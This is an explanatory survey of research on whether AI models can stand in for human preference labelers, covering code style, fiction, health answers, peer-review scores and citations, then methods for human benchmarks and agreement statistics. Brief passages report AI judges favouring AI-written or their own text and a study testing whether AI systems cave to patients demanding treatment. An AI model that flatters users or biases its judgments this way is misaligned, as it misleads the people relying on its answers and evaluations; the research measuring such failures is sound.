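Programmers often disagree about style even when they agree that the code works. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ in one respect: how many comments they contain, how far they split the work into functions, how readable they are, or how much time and memory they need. Three of 73 experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). Five models then rated the same pairs.

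Four of the models mostly used the ends of the scale, while the experts spread their ratings more evenly. The fifth, GPT-5 mini, came close to the experts' overall distribution. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, it scored 0.12, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.72 for the worst model. But GPT-5 mini was less accurate on individual pairs than three of the other models, with ratings that were on average 1.85 points from the mean of the three experts. This resembles the simulated respondents that reproduced a population's answers but misjudged individuals.

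The experts' ratings differed from each other by 1.74 points on average, which can't be compared directly with GPT-5 mini's distance from their average rating. Comparing a model with an average rewards middling ratings that none of the experts gave, so GPT-5 mini may look almost as close to the experts as they are to each other. For one pair of programs that generate Fibonacci numbers, the experts gave ratings of 5, 1 and 1, which average 2.33. GPT-5 mini's rating of 3 was only 0.67 points from that average, but two points from every expert's rating.

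The team also asked 13 models to choose between two written descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two programs that fit those descriptions. GPT-5 mini chose the program that matched its stated preference only 25 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 27 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash 35 percent. Random choice would have matched about half the time. One small model, Qwen3-8B, seemed far more consistent at 90 percent, but it was choosing by position and never picked the same option again when the researchers reversed the order.

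People's stated priorities can also differ from their actual choices, as the PRISM data on chatbot users showed. But a developer can't assume that models' stated priorities and choices differ in the same way. A model may answer differently when asked which style programmers prefer than when shown the code.

The team examined 20 disagreements about efficiency and found that some came from unstated assumptions. GPT-5 mini sometimes favored the program that was faster in typical cases, while an expert had considered the worst case. Either choice could be reasonable, depending on the job. In other cases the model made an error about the code, either choosing an inefficient program because it looked simpler or ignoring well-known facts about how fast an algorithm runs.

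### Creative writing

Models have done especially badly at predicting taste in fiction and poetry. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of creative pieces, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The researchers first removed pieces with obvious errors, and trained annotators scored the rest. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same piece and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Removing the most contested pairs should have made the task easier, but 14 language models picked the preferred piece only 53.9 percent of the time on average. The best result was 68.7 percent, in English.

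One reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring did much better, at 81.8 percent in English and 73.3 percent in Chinese. So the annotators' taste was consistent enough for a model to predict much of it. Reasoning alone can't explain the result, though, because two similar reward models scored between 50 and 63 percent.

Somewhat newer language models did little better on a sample of the same collection. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, report 52.7 percent for GPT-5.2, 58.4 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 59.1 percent for GLM-5.1. Giving GPT-5.2 written criteria raised its figure to 57.2 percent. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which may do better.

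A model can match human judgments more closely on whether a response follows instructions than on how well it is written. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) describes a test with 30 pairs of responses, each judged by one person. The model agreed with the reviewer 63.3 percent of the time on which response followed the instructions better, and 40.0 percent on which was better written. Reviewers could also call a tie, so guessing would give less than 50 percent agreement. Kappa, adjusted to give credit for near misses, was 0.54 for following instructions and 0.08 for quality. Thirty pairs are very few, but the difference is in the direction that proxy research predicts.

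Models also tend to rate AI-written stories too highly. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories by Reddit users with 100 by five recent models. Llama 3.3 70B and 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, with authorship hidden.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: AI stories |
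|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People found the two sets of stories about equally good, and rated the AI stories clearly higher only for elaboration and authenticity. Llama rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. It gave every AI story a perfect score on six of them, so its scores on those six could not distinguish a good AI story from a mediocre one.

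Llama also predicted poorly which human stories people liked. Its rankings of the stories correlated with people's at 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had only about two human ratings, which would weaken the correlation even for an excellent model. Most participants were native Italian speakers who could read the stories in Italian. Gemini had translated the human stories, which may have made them more like the AI ones and hidden a real preference.

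Some evidence is more positive. *LitBench* (2025) found that the strongest general models judged creative writing almost as well as models trained for the task, although its labels came from Reddit upvotes, which depend on more than quality. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a model's novelty scores helped predict which of two passages experts would prefer.

Part of the conflict comes from whose preferences the labels are meant to match. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) notes that ordinary readers often prefer AI stories to human ones, while literary experts have consistently favored professional writers. A model that favors AI stories could therefore be a fair proxy for casual readers but a bad one for editors. In Tutone's study, such a model was wrong about ordinary readers too, because they had hardly any preference.

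### Languages and cultures with less training data

Proxies do worse when they know less about the target, so AI labels should be less accurate for people whose language and culture are rare in the training data. Comparing English with Chinese is a weak test of this, because models train on a lot of Chinese text. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini and trained annotators checked medical responses against the same explicit criteria, a task that leaves little room for personal preference. They agreed on 96.1 percent of the criteria in English and 94.7 percent in Chinese.

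*Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) compared creativity ratings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o with the average ratings of two people, who agreed closely with each other. Claude's ratings were close to the human average for both human and AI texts, while GPT-4o tended to rate AI texts above human ones. At least one model could therefore approximate human ratings in Persian, but two raters can't represent Persian readers, and both models are now old.

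None of this shows how well AI labels would match human preferences in a language with far less written text, such as Wolof. A developer who wants to serve Wolof speakers would need preference labels from some of them before trusting a model's. The same applies to cultural differences within a language, since a model that writes excellent English may still misjudge which wedding speech a family in Lagos would prefer.

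### Health answers

In medicine, the accuracy of AI labels depends heavily on the question. Models do well when someone has already turned the judgment into a checklist, as in the English and Chinese comparison, and when the task is to recognize plain behavior. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) used 95 simulated emergency-care conversations in which a patient pressed an AI system for treatment. Two clinicians and a panel of three models recorded whether the system gave in. The panel's kappa with the two clinicians was 0.96 and 0.94. But the clinicians labeled 5 and 11 percent of the conversations as avoidance, a label the panel never used, so overall agreement can be excellent even when a model misses a whole category.

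Models have trouble judging whether an answer leaves out something important. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had recorded what each answer omitted and how harmful the omission could be. If one incomplete and one complete answer were picked at random, a model's scores would rank the incomplete one as worse between 49 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the instructions, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

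The instructions also affected whether a model missed incomplete answers or wrongly flagged complete ones. With a simple three-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B caught none of the incomplete answers. After the researchers added examples and told it to look for omissions, it caught 51 percent but also flagged many complete answers. With a more detailed scale, GPT-5 mini caught 93 percent. But only 35 percent of the answers it flagged were incomplete, compared with 34 percent of all answers, so its flags were of almost no use to a clinician.

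Even when a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed about what was missing only 24.6 percent of the time. In one case about exercise, the clinician wanted a warning about weights falling on the abdomen, while the model wanted a list of conditions that make exercise unsafe, such as preeclampsia. Both points might matter, but a preference label would show only that the model and the clinician agreed.

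The same paper reports somewhat better results, 50 to 66 percent, on a larger collection called HealthBench. But GPT-4.1 had graded those answers against criteria that clinicians wrote, so these percentages partly measure agreement between models.

The fullest comparison with physicians is *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, in which Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on clinical reasoning responses that physicians had already scored. The table shows the best model for each task.

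| Task | Physicians with each other | Best model with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual patient cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency room cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Published case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Treatment and management decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The last column shows the best of eight models, picked after seeing the results, so it looks better than what a developer could expect from choosing one in advance. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with physicians 68 percent of the time, while Claude and GPT-5 agreed with them only about 30 percent of the time.

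No model scored consistently too high or too low. Claude gave the published case conferences an average score of 71 percent, compared with 88 percent from physicians, but it scored the emergency room cases slightly higher than they did. GPT-5 scored the landmark cases 15 points too low. A developer who measured Claude's bias on either the conferences or the emergency room cases and used it to correct the scores on the other set would have moved those scores further from the physicians'.

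Physicians also disagree with each other about how to judge a response. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), they agreed 55 to 75 percent of the time on whether a response met a given criterion, and models agreed with physicians at the same rates. A study cited in *AI Consilium* (2026) found that the best of five models reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. So a model that agrees with clinicians on one criterion, such as accuracy, may not judge another, such as safety, well.

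Models also differ from each other less than physicians do. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave 12 models and 25 physicians the same 50 clinical decisions, chosen to involve conflicting values. Pairs of models chose the same action in 60 to 92 percent of cases, pairs of physicians in 38 to 82 percent, and pairs of one model and one physician in 28 to 76 percent. Adding more models to a labeling panel would therefore add less variety than adding more physicians.

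### Harm and offense

Readers differ in what offends them, so a single label can hide a serious error. Suppose a joke offends 15 percent of all readers but 70 percent of a group that makes up a tenth of them. The label "not offensive" would match the judgment of 85 percent of readers but be wrong for most of that group. Detecting the error would require ratings from the group's own members.

Agreement between models can't replace human ratings. Cao and colleagues found that when two models preferred different responses overall, they still agreed 91.5 percent of the time on which one was more harmful. But if the models learned similar ideas of harm from similar text, they could all be wrong about the same people. In simulated surveys, models also exaggerated some group differences and missed others, so a developer can't safely assume that they ignore such differences.

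Readers' ratings matter less when the label's role is only to extend a company's own harm policy.

### Scores for research papers

Some conferences publish their peer reviewers' scores, which makes an unusually large comparison with AI scores possible. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) had four models score 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a major machine learning conference. Three to five people had scored each paper from 1 to 10.

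With a basic prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored papers 1.46 points higher than the reviewers did on average. Its score differed from an individual reviewer's by 1.83 points, while two reviewers differed by 1.40. A prompt that told the model to be selective cut the average excess to 0.20 points but barely improved the correlation between its ranking of the papers and the reviewers', which went from 0.38 to 0.39. Another prompt told the model to lower its first score by a point or more. Its average score then almost exactly matched the reviewers', but the correlation fell to 0.32.

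Across ten prompts, the highest correlation between DeepSeek's scores and reviewers' scores was 0.42. A much smaller, older language model trained on reviewers' scores reached 0.61 on papers it had not seen. This suggests that the papers' text contains much information about what reviewers will like, and that DeepSeek doesn't weigh that information as reviewers do.

The size and direction of the difference also varied by field. To compare fields, the researchers rescaled each model's scores to match the reviewers' overall average and spread. After this adjustment, all four models scored learning theory papers 0.36 to 0.62 points too low. They scored papers on the social and ethical side of AI too high and ranked them less accurately. For papers on generative models and reinforcement learning, the gap was at most 0.11 points.

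Reviewers agreed with each other less about the ethics papers than about most others, so the human average is less reliable there. That could help explain the poor ranking, but random disagreement among reviewers wouldn't raise the models' scores. Mathematical content may partly explain the results for theory papers. All four models were harsher, relative to reviewers, on papers with many formulas, by 0.10 to 0.29 points after the researchers adjusted for other features.

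### Citations in long answers

Proxy research would predict that AI models and people differ little in how they respond to citations, because anyone can count the citations in an answer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a site where researchers choose between AI answers to scientific questions. It estimates how several features of an answer affected the choices of 102 researchers and four open models. These estimates show what influenced the choices, but not how often the models and the researchers agreed.

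The researchers preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but contained fewer citations. An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win if its citations were one standard deviation more varied than its rival's, with other features held constant. Having one standard deviation more citations made it 3.5 points less likely to win.

The models gave more weight to variety, which raised an answer's chance of being preferred by 5.2 to 7.5 points. They differed on citation count. Skywork-Critic, which its developers trained to compare responses, penalized extra citations by 12.8 points, far more than people did, while two other models showed no clear effect. So the models mostly erred in how much weight they gave a visible feature, and only sometimes in whether they favored or penalized it.

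Unlike the researchers, the models could not open the cited sources. They could see how many papers were cited but not check whether those papers supported the claim. A list of ten different papers may look impressive until a reader opens them and finds that three don't support the claim.

Similar problems arise when models judge whole research reports. In the benchmark by Chen, Dong and their co-authors, GPT-5.2 matched experts' comparisons of Chinese research reports 47 percent of the time without written criteria and 71 percent with them. On a harder set of 640 reports in Chinese and English, criteria raised agreement only from 36 to 44 percent. A tied score counted as an error unless the experts had also called a tie, so these figures somewhat overstate how often the model disagreed with the experts.

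### Longer and more formal text

People often favor long responses, as the PRISM ratings showed, so the preference for length that worries many developers is an error only if it is stronger or weaker in the model than in the people it stands in for. If users choose the longer response 60 percent of the time and a model does so 75 percent of the time, the model's excess is 15 percentage points, not the 25 points that separate it from an even split.

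The SciArena comparisons give good evidence that some AI judges favor long answers more than researchers do. With content and citations held constant, researchers showed no clear preference for longer answers, while Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred them. Skywork-Critic did not, possibly because of its special training. When Hou and colleagues told the models to disregard length, at least 97 percent of their choices stayed the same, so developers shouldn't rely on such an instruction to correct the bias.

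AI labels do not always favor length. In the peer review data, all four models were slightly harsher than reviewers on papers with longer main texts, though the effect was clear for only two of them. Relative to reviewers, the models were much more generous to papers with long titles. After adjustment, the third of papers with the longest titles gained 0.74 to 0.91 points relative to the third with the shortest. A long title may describe a paper's contribution more fully, so the models might not be responding to length itself. The right length also varies with the target. Cao and colleagues found that wordier responses tended to win in one dataset and lose in another.

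Formality is harder to isolate because formal responses are often also longer and better organized. Karouzos and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to give accurate, comprehensive and well-structured answers to cooking questions, then had GPT-5 nano compare them with replies from Reddit users. GPT-5 nano preferred Llama's answers 97.5 percent of the time, but any of those qualities, or a formal tone, could explain the result.

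A cleaner test would be to rewrite one answer in a chatty style and a formal one, keeping the facts and length the same. If users split evenly between the two versions and the model almost always picked the formal one, formality would be the likely cause of the difference.

### Text that resembles the model's own

A model that compares its own response with another's may favor its own, a tendency researchers call self-preference. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that earlier work found models can recognize and favor their own text, and that later work linked the preference to how familiar the text is, whichever model wrote it. Self-preference would be the counterpart of projection in human proxies.

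A high win rate for a model's own responses doesn't prove bias, because they may be better. Suppose a model compares 100 of its own responses with 100 from a rival, and people judge the same pairs:

| | Model picks its own | Model picks the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the model's own (60 pairs) | 54 | 6 |
| People prefer the rival's (40 pairs) | 16 | 24 |

The model picks its own response in 70 of 100 pairs. People prefer that response in 60 of the 100, so most of the model's apparent favoritism matches human preferences. Its errors are evidence of bias, because it rejects its own response in 10 percent of the pairs where people prefer it, but rejects the rival response in 40 percent of the pairs where people prefer that one.

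If an AI labeler's errors mostly favor its own responses, and those responses are longer, the cause could be a bias toward length rather than toward its own text. A developer can check this by comparing pairs of similar length and by having models from other companies label the same pairs. If those models make the same errors, the cause is probably a shared bias rather than a bias toward one model's text. For questions with a correct answer, the developer should also check the facts, because people may have preferred a wrong response.

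By this standard, the story ratings are good evidence of a bias toward AI text, but not of self-preference in the strict sense, because other models wrote the AI stories. Llama scored those stories higher than the human ones on every measure. Quality as readers perceive it can't explain this, since people saw little difference between the two groups. Familiarity may partly explain the bias. Llama tended to give human stories higher scores, even for surprise and originality, when their wording was easier for a language model to predict. This relationship disappeared among the AI stories, perhaps because nearly all of them had top scores.

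The cooking result is much weaker evidence because it came from another model, not from people. Karouzos and colleagues took the 97.5 percent figure as a sign that Llama's answers were better than the Reddit replies, and they may well be right. For example, when asked why recipes put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one Reddit user recommended potatoes but didn't answer the question, and most cooks would probably prefer a reply that did.

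Buckley and colleagues tested Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini for self-preference on four of their five clinical reasoning tasks and found no systematic sign of it. The models scored each response against a detailed rubric, which may leave less room for style to influence the scores. So a developer should test for self-preference on the actual task, especially when the same model writes and labels the responses.

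### Predictions and findings

Proxy research suggests three questions about a domain before collecting labels: whether the labeler has access to the information that determines the answer, whether people in the target population agree with each other, and whether the labeler has good information about that population. The table compares the predictions based on these questions with the evidence.

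| Domain | Prediction | Finding | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical questions | Mostly visible, fairly simple, familiar target: agreement close to that between people | **Held.** Close on engineering, unclear on cooking | Weak: 60 pairs per forum, and no labels from the people who asked |
| Code style | Private and contested: a realistic overall picture with many individual errors | **Partly failed.** True of GPT-5 mini, but four other models also got the overall picture wrong | Moderate: many pairs and experts, but no direct comparison with one expert's accuracy |
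| Creative writing | Private and contested: poor prediction of individual choices | **Held.** Often little better than guessing, with a tilt toward AI stories | Moderate: large tests of accuracy, but only one model in the main test of the tilt |
| Less familiar languages and cultures | Unfamiliar target: lower accuracy | **Unsettled.** Slightly lower in Chinese on explicit criteria; in Persian, it depended on the model | Very weak: no good comparison here for languages with little written text |
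| Health: explicit criteria and plain behavior | Visible and simple: high agreement | **Held,** except that models missed avoidance | Good for these tasks |
| Health: completeness | The answer is on the page, so fairly high agreement | **Failed.** Near chance, because spotting an omission takes knowledge that is not on the page | Moderate: three models, none of them among the strongest of 2026 |
| Harm and offense | Contested, with some unfamiliar groups: errors that differ by group | **Untested.** Agreement between models says nothing about any group's reaction | No good comparison with the groups' own ratings |
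| Research papers | Complex and contested: weak ranking, and scores that are too low if models err as health proxies usually do | **Partly failed.** Ranking was weak, but DeepSeek's scores were too high, and the direction varied by field after adjustment | Good for one conference in one year |
| Citations in long answers | Visible and easy to count: little divergence | **Failed.** Models gave variety too much weight and disagreed about quantity | Good for four open models on scientific questions |

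## Building a human benchmark and measuring agreement

A model can agree closely with physicians on one set of cases and much less closely on another, so a developer can't rely on an agreement figure from someone else's task. It is safer to build a human benchmark, a set of items labeled by people from the target population, and check the AI labels against it. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model could label the responses of its chatbot, which people use for cooking, programming and personal messages.

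### Collecting the human labels

The company should start with a random sample of the prompts its users send, each with a pair of responses from its current models. Public datasets are more convenient, but the AI labeler may have seen them in training, a risk that Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) acknowledge for their own tests in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The company should keep pairs that people disagree on, because the AI labeler will have to label those too. If only 5 percent of prompts concern personal messages, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 50, too few to analyze. The company can sample more of these and give each less weight in the overall figure.

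The company next needs to recruit raters from its target population. The users who sent the prompts are ideal, because anyone else would be answering on their behalf. Many will ignore the request, so the company may need methods from survey research that Eckman and colleagues describe, such as small gifts and repeated reminders. It can also weight the answers. If women make up half of users but 30 percent of raters, each woman's label counts 1.67 times and each man's 0.71 times. Weighting corrects only for characteristics the company has recorded, and some crowdworkers give false details to protect their privacy.

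Before the main round, a few raters should explain the question in their own words. The company should also randomize the order of the pairs and which response appears first. A very hateful post can make the next one seem milder, and in one experiment raters flagged fewer tweets as they went on. Offering a "don't know" option is probably safe. In another experiment, where half of the labelers had this option, fewer than 3 percent of answers were "don't know" and the overall distribution of labels did not change.

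Each pair needs labels from several people, because a contested pair can't be distinguished from a rater's mistake with only one label. Three is a workable minimum, but it gives only a rough estimate of users' preferences on any one pair. Three random raters will split 27 percent of the time even if 90 percent of users prefer response A, and they will be unanimous 25 percent of the time if users are evenly divided.

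The same raters should also relabel perhaps a tenth of the pairs several days later, with the order of the two responses swapped. This shows how often raters repeat their own choices.

Raters should not see the AI labels. Checking a suggested label is faster than labeling from scratch, but Eckman and colleagues warn that labelers may trust the suggestion and leave its errors in place. Similarly, when an interviewer reminds survey respondents of their previous answer, they tend to say it still applies. A benchmark made by raters who had seen the AI labels would overstate the model's agreement with people. Agreement would also be overstated if the company measured it on the same items it had used to choose among twenty labeling prompts, so it should choose the prompt using separate items.

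Finally, the company should measure agreement separately for each domain and each user group. Suppose the model agrees with raters on 85 percent of cooking pairs, 80 percent of programming pairs and 55 percent of pairs about personal messages. If these domains make up 60, 35 and 5 percent of use, overall agreement is 82 percent, even though the model does little better than guessing on messages.

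### How stable human labels are

Even a carefully built benchmark is an imperfect standard. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have put great effort into combining preference labels and very little into checking whether the labels record preferences at all. They start from Converse's 1964 finding that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were often almost unrelated. This suggests that many had no opinion and answered anyway.

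To look for this in AI data, the researchers searched two datasets for very similar items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points. In the PRISM chatbot ratings, 19.9 percent of pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, the figure was 35.7 percent.

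The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them one prompt really was more harmful than the other. Large differences were still common in the three pairs with equivalent meanings, where 29 percent of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, although the requests differed mainly in their technical wording.

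In PRISM, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. PRISM raters usually saw several responses together, so the score may have depended partly on what else was on the screen, but this seems unlikely to explain such a wide range. The paper distinguishes four types of response:

| Type | What the answer reflects | Same rater, same response | Suggested treatment |
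|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task requires an answer | A greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot, which depends on what comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or carelessness | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
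| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though not always a settled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which a rater gave the same response different scores into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine preference. These counts don't show how common each type is among all labels, because the researchers selected cases in which the score changed by at least 15 points, which leaves out people with stable preferences. The sorting also depended on the researchers' own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about a greeting.

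Repeating items won't reveal every problem. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may take it to mean comforting. Each could answer repeated items the same way every time, and the company would mistake a difference in interpretation for a difference in taste. Interviewing raters is a better way to discover this.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Unstable labels matter more when their errors don't cancel out, and in PluriHarms they apparently didn't. The less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

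The scale itself may explain part of the result, so the remaining raters weren't necessarily right. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 will look consistent because their ratings have little room to differ. Removing inconsistent raters would then raise the share of severe ones. Still, the finding shows that a majority verdict can depend heavily on whose labels a developer keeps. Screening raters by background wouldn't reduce the inconsistency much, since demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of it.

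Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persisted among raters who had passed attention checks, which they offer as evidence against blaming careless raters. They also argue against expecting errors to average out over many labels, because inconsistent raters gave lower harm ratings. This second argument is weaker if the scale produced some of the difference.

A more technical objection is that a better statistical model of noise could account for the problem. The paper accepts that such models exist but argues that an uninformative label needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. This seems right, and a developer who has only one label from each person can't tell the two apart. Some also object that repeated labels cost too much, but the researchers answer that even a small set of repeats is informative.

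Another objection is that human feedback will matter less as developers train more on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers reply that human judgments remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. They concede that nobody yet knows how common unstable labels are across datasets, or whether filtering them out produces better models.

### Disagreeing with an unstable answer

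If people contradict themselves, some of an AI labeler's apparent errors may not be errors. Suppose each rater has a stable preference about every pair but sometimes slips and picks the wrong response, with the same probability e each time. The rater's two answers match if both are correct or both are slips, so:

self-agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If raters repeat their own choice 80 percent of the time, e, the chance that an answer differs from the rater's true preference, is about 0.11. A model that knew every rater's true preference would therefore match a single answer about 89 percent of the time. An AI labeler with 80 percent agreement would be 9 points below that maximum, rather than 20 points below a maximum of 100 percent.

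This calculation assumes that the rater has a true preference. If a rater has no preference between two greetings, neither label is correct, and if a model picks the same greeting every time, its labels show a preference that the rater doesn't have. So when an AI label disagrees with a rater's unstable answer, that is weak evidence that the label is wrong and no evidence that it is right.

The company can use its repeated items to separate these cases. If a rater chose A both times and the model chose B, the model has probably misjudged that person. If the rater chose A and then B, the pair provides little evidence about the model's accuracy. Reporting agreement only on pairs that raters answered consistently would make the benchmark easier than real use, so the company should report agreement on all pairs too.

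### High agreement with a low kappa

Even when people's answers are stable, two common measures can give opposite impressions. For *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues interviewed 200 emergency department patients and the relatives or friends who had come with them. They excluded anyone who had come in with a diagnosed stroke. They asked each person to imagine an acute stroke and choose between tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, and no treatment.

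| | Patient wants tPA | Patient refuses tPA |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy chooses tPA | 95.5% | 2% |
| Proxy refuses tPA | 2% | 0.5% |

Patients and proxies agreed 96 percent of the time (95.5 + 0.5). But kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.18. Both groups chose tPA 97.5 percent of the time, so chance agreement is very high:

- Both choose tPA by chance: 0.975 × 0.975 = 0.9506
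- Both refuse it by chance: 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.0006
- Chance agreement: 0.9512, or 95.1 percent
- Kappa: (0.96 − 0.9512) / (1 − 0.9512) = 0.18

Researchers call this the kappa paradox. Bryant and colleagues considered kappa misleading here and also reported an AC1 of 0.96. AC1 uses a much lower estimate of chance agreement than kappa does when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

The 96 percent figure measures how often a proxy's answer would lead to the treatment the patient wanted. The five patients who refused tPA show how well proxies can recognize an unusual patient. Their proxies identified only one of them, which is largely why kappa is low.

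The interviews also included choices between tPA and a procedure to remove the clot, and between tPA and each of two clinical trials. As a baseline, the last column below shows how often someone would have been right by always giving the patients' most common answer.

| Choice | Proxies agreed with patients | Kappa | Most common answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 0.18 | 97.5% |
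| tPA or clot removal | 87% | 0.07 | 90.5% |
| tPA or a standard trial | 74% | 0.11 | 78.5% |
| tPA or an adaptive trial | 49% | −0.02 | 58% |

The baseline does better than the proxies in all four rows, although it has the advantage of being based on what most patients chose. A developer should report the baseline next to raw agreement and kappa, and also show how often the AI label is right when people choose the less common answer.

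### Why the majority label looks better than a person

Developers often compare a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, as Lee and colleagues did for summaries. A model can match or beat the human figure even if its labels never reflect the minority's views, so doing so does not by itself show that the model can do a person's job.

Suppose on every item, 70 percent of people prefer response A and the rest prefer B. Two people chosen at random both pick A 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both pick B 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree 58 percent of the time. A labeler that always picks A agrees with a random person 70 percent of the time, which is 12 points higher than the agreement between two people, even though it uses no information about the responses. A labeler that picks A at random 70 percent of the time would reproduce the mix of human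 answers but agree with a random person only 58 percent of the time.

The constant label would have a kappa of zero, because its agreement with people is no better than chance. But suppose that 70 percent of people prefer A on half of the items, 70 percent prefer B on the other half, and the model always picks the majority's choice. Kappa is 0.40 between the model and a person but only 0.16 between two people. The model has learned something useful, but its labels leave out the 30 percent who disagree with the majority on each item.

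If the range of views matters, the company should test the model's predicted shares instead of single labels. Among pairs where the model predicts that 70 percent of raters will choose A, about 70 percent of the raters' choices should be A. The predictions must also differ between pairs, since a model that predicts the overall average for every pair could pass this check.

### The alternative annotator test

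Comparing two agreement figures also leaves open whether the gap between them is due to chance. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes-or-no answer about whether a model can replace a human annotator, their term for a rater. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same random sample of items, and so does the model.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher checks how many of the remaining people that person agrees with, and how many the model agrees with.
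3. The researcher calculates how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε, that allows for the lower cost of AI labels. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
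5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that, for one item, Ana and Ben choose response A, Carla chooses B and the model chooses A. With Carla set aside, the model agrees with both Ana and Ben and she agrees with neither, so the model does better. With Ana set aside, she and the model each agree with Ben but not with Carla, so they tie. Setting Ben aside also produces a tie.

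The margin, ε, can decide the result. Suppose a test has 100 items and three people, and the model does at least as well as each person on 80 percent of items, while each person does at least as well as the model on 85 percent, so the model is slightly worse than everyone. With ε = 0.2 it passes, because a 5-point shortfall is clearly inside the 20-point allowance. With ε = 0.1 it fails, and the same percentages would pass only with about 500 items. The developer should therefore choose and justify the margin before seeing the results.

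The t-test needs at least 30 items per person to be reliable. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, models that could pass with ε = 0.2 usually did so with fewer than 100 items, while ε = 0.1 typically took 100 to 150. A company with several domains should test each one separately and correct for all the comparisons together. For example, five domains with three people each require 15 comparisons. The company would then report how many domains the model passed in, such as three out of five.

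The results show the need for separate tests. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on features involving color but did poorly on those involving shape. The dataset closest to preference labeling was MT-Bench, in which experts compared two chatbot conversations. None of the six models, including GPT-4o, passed on that dataset, though all six are now old.

### What a pass means

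A model that passes is an acceptable substitute for one more rater from the same group, given its lower cost. Passing doesn't show that the model is accurate in any deeper sense, and the model may not represent the whole group. Calderon and colleagues prove that, on tasks with separate categories, a model scores best on their measure by always giving the majority's answer. This is the same behavior that made the 70 percent label look better than a person.

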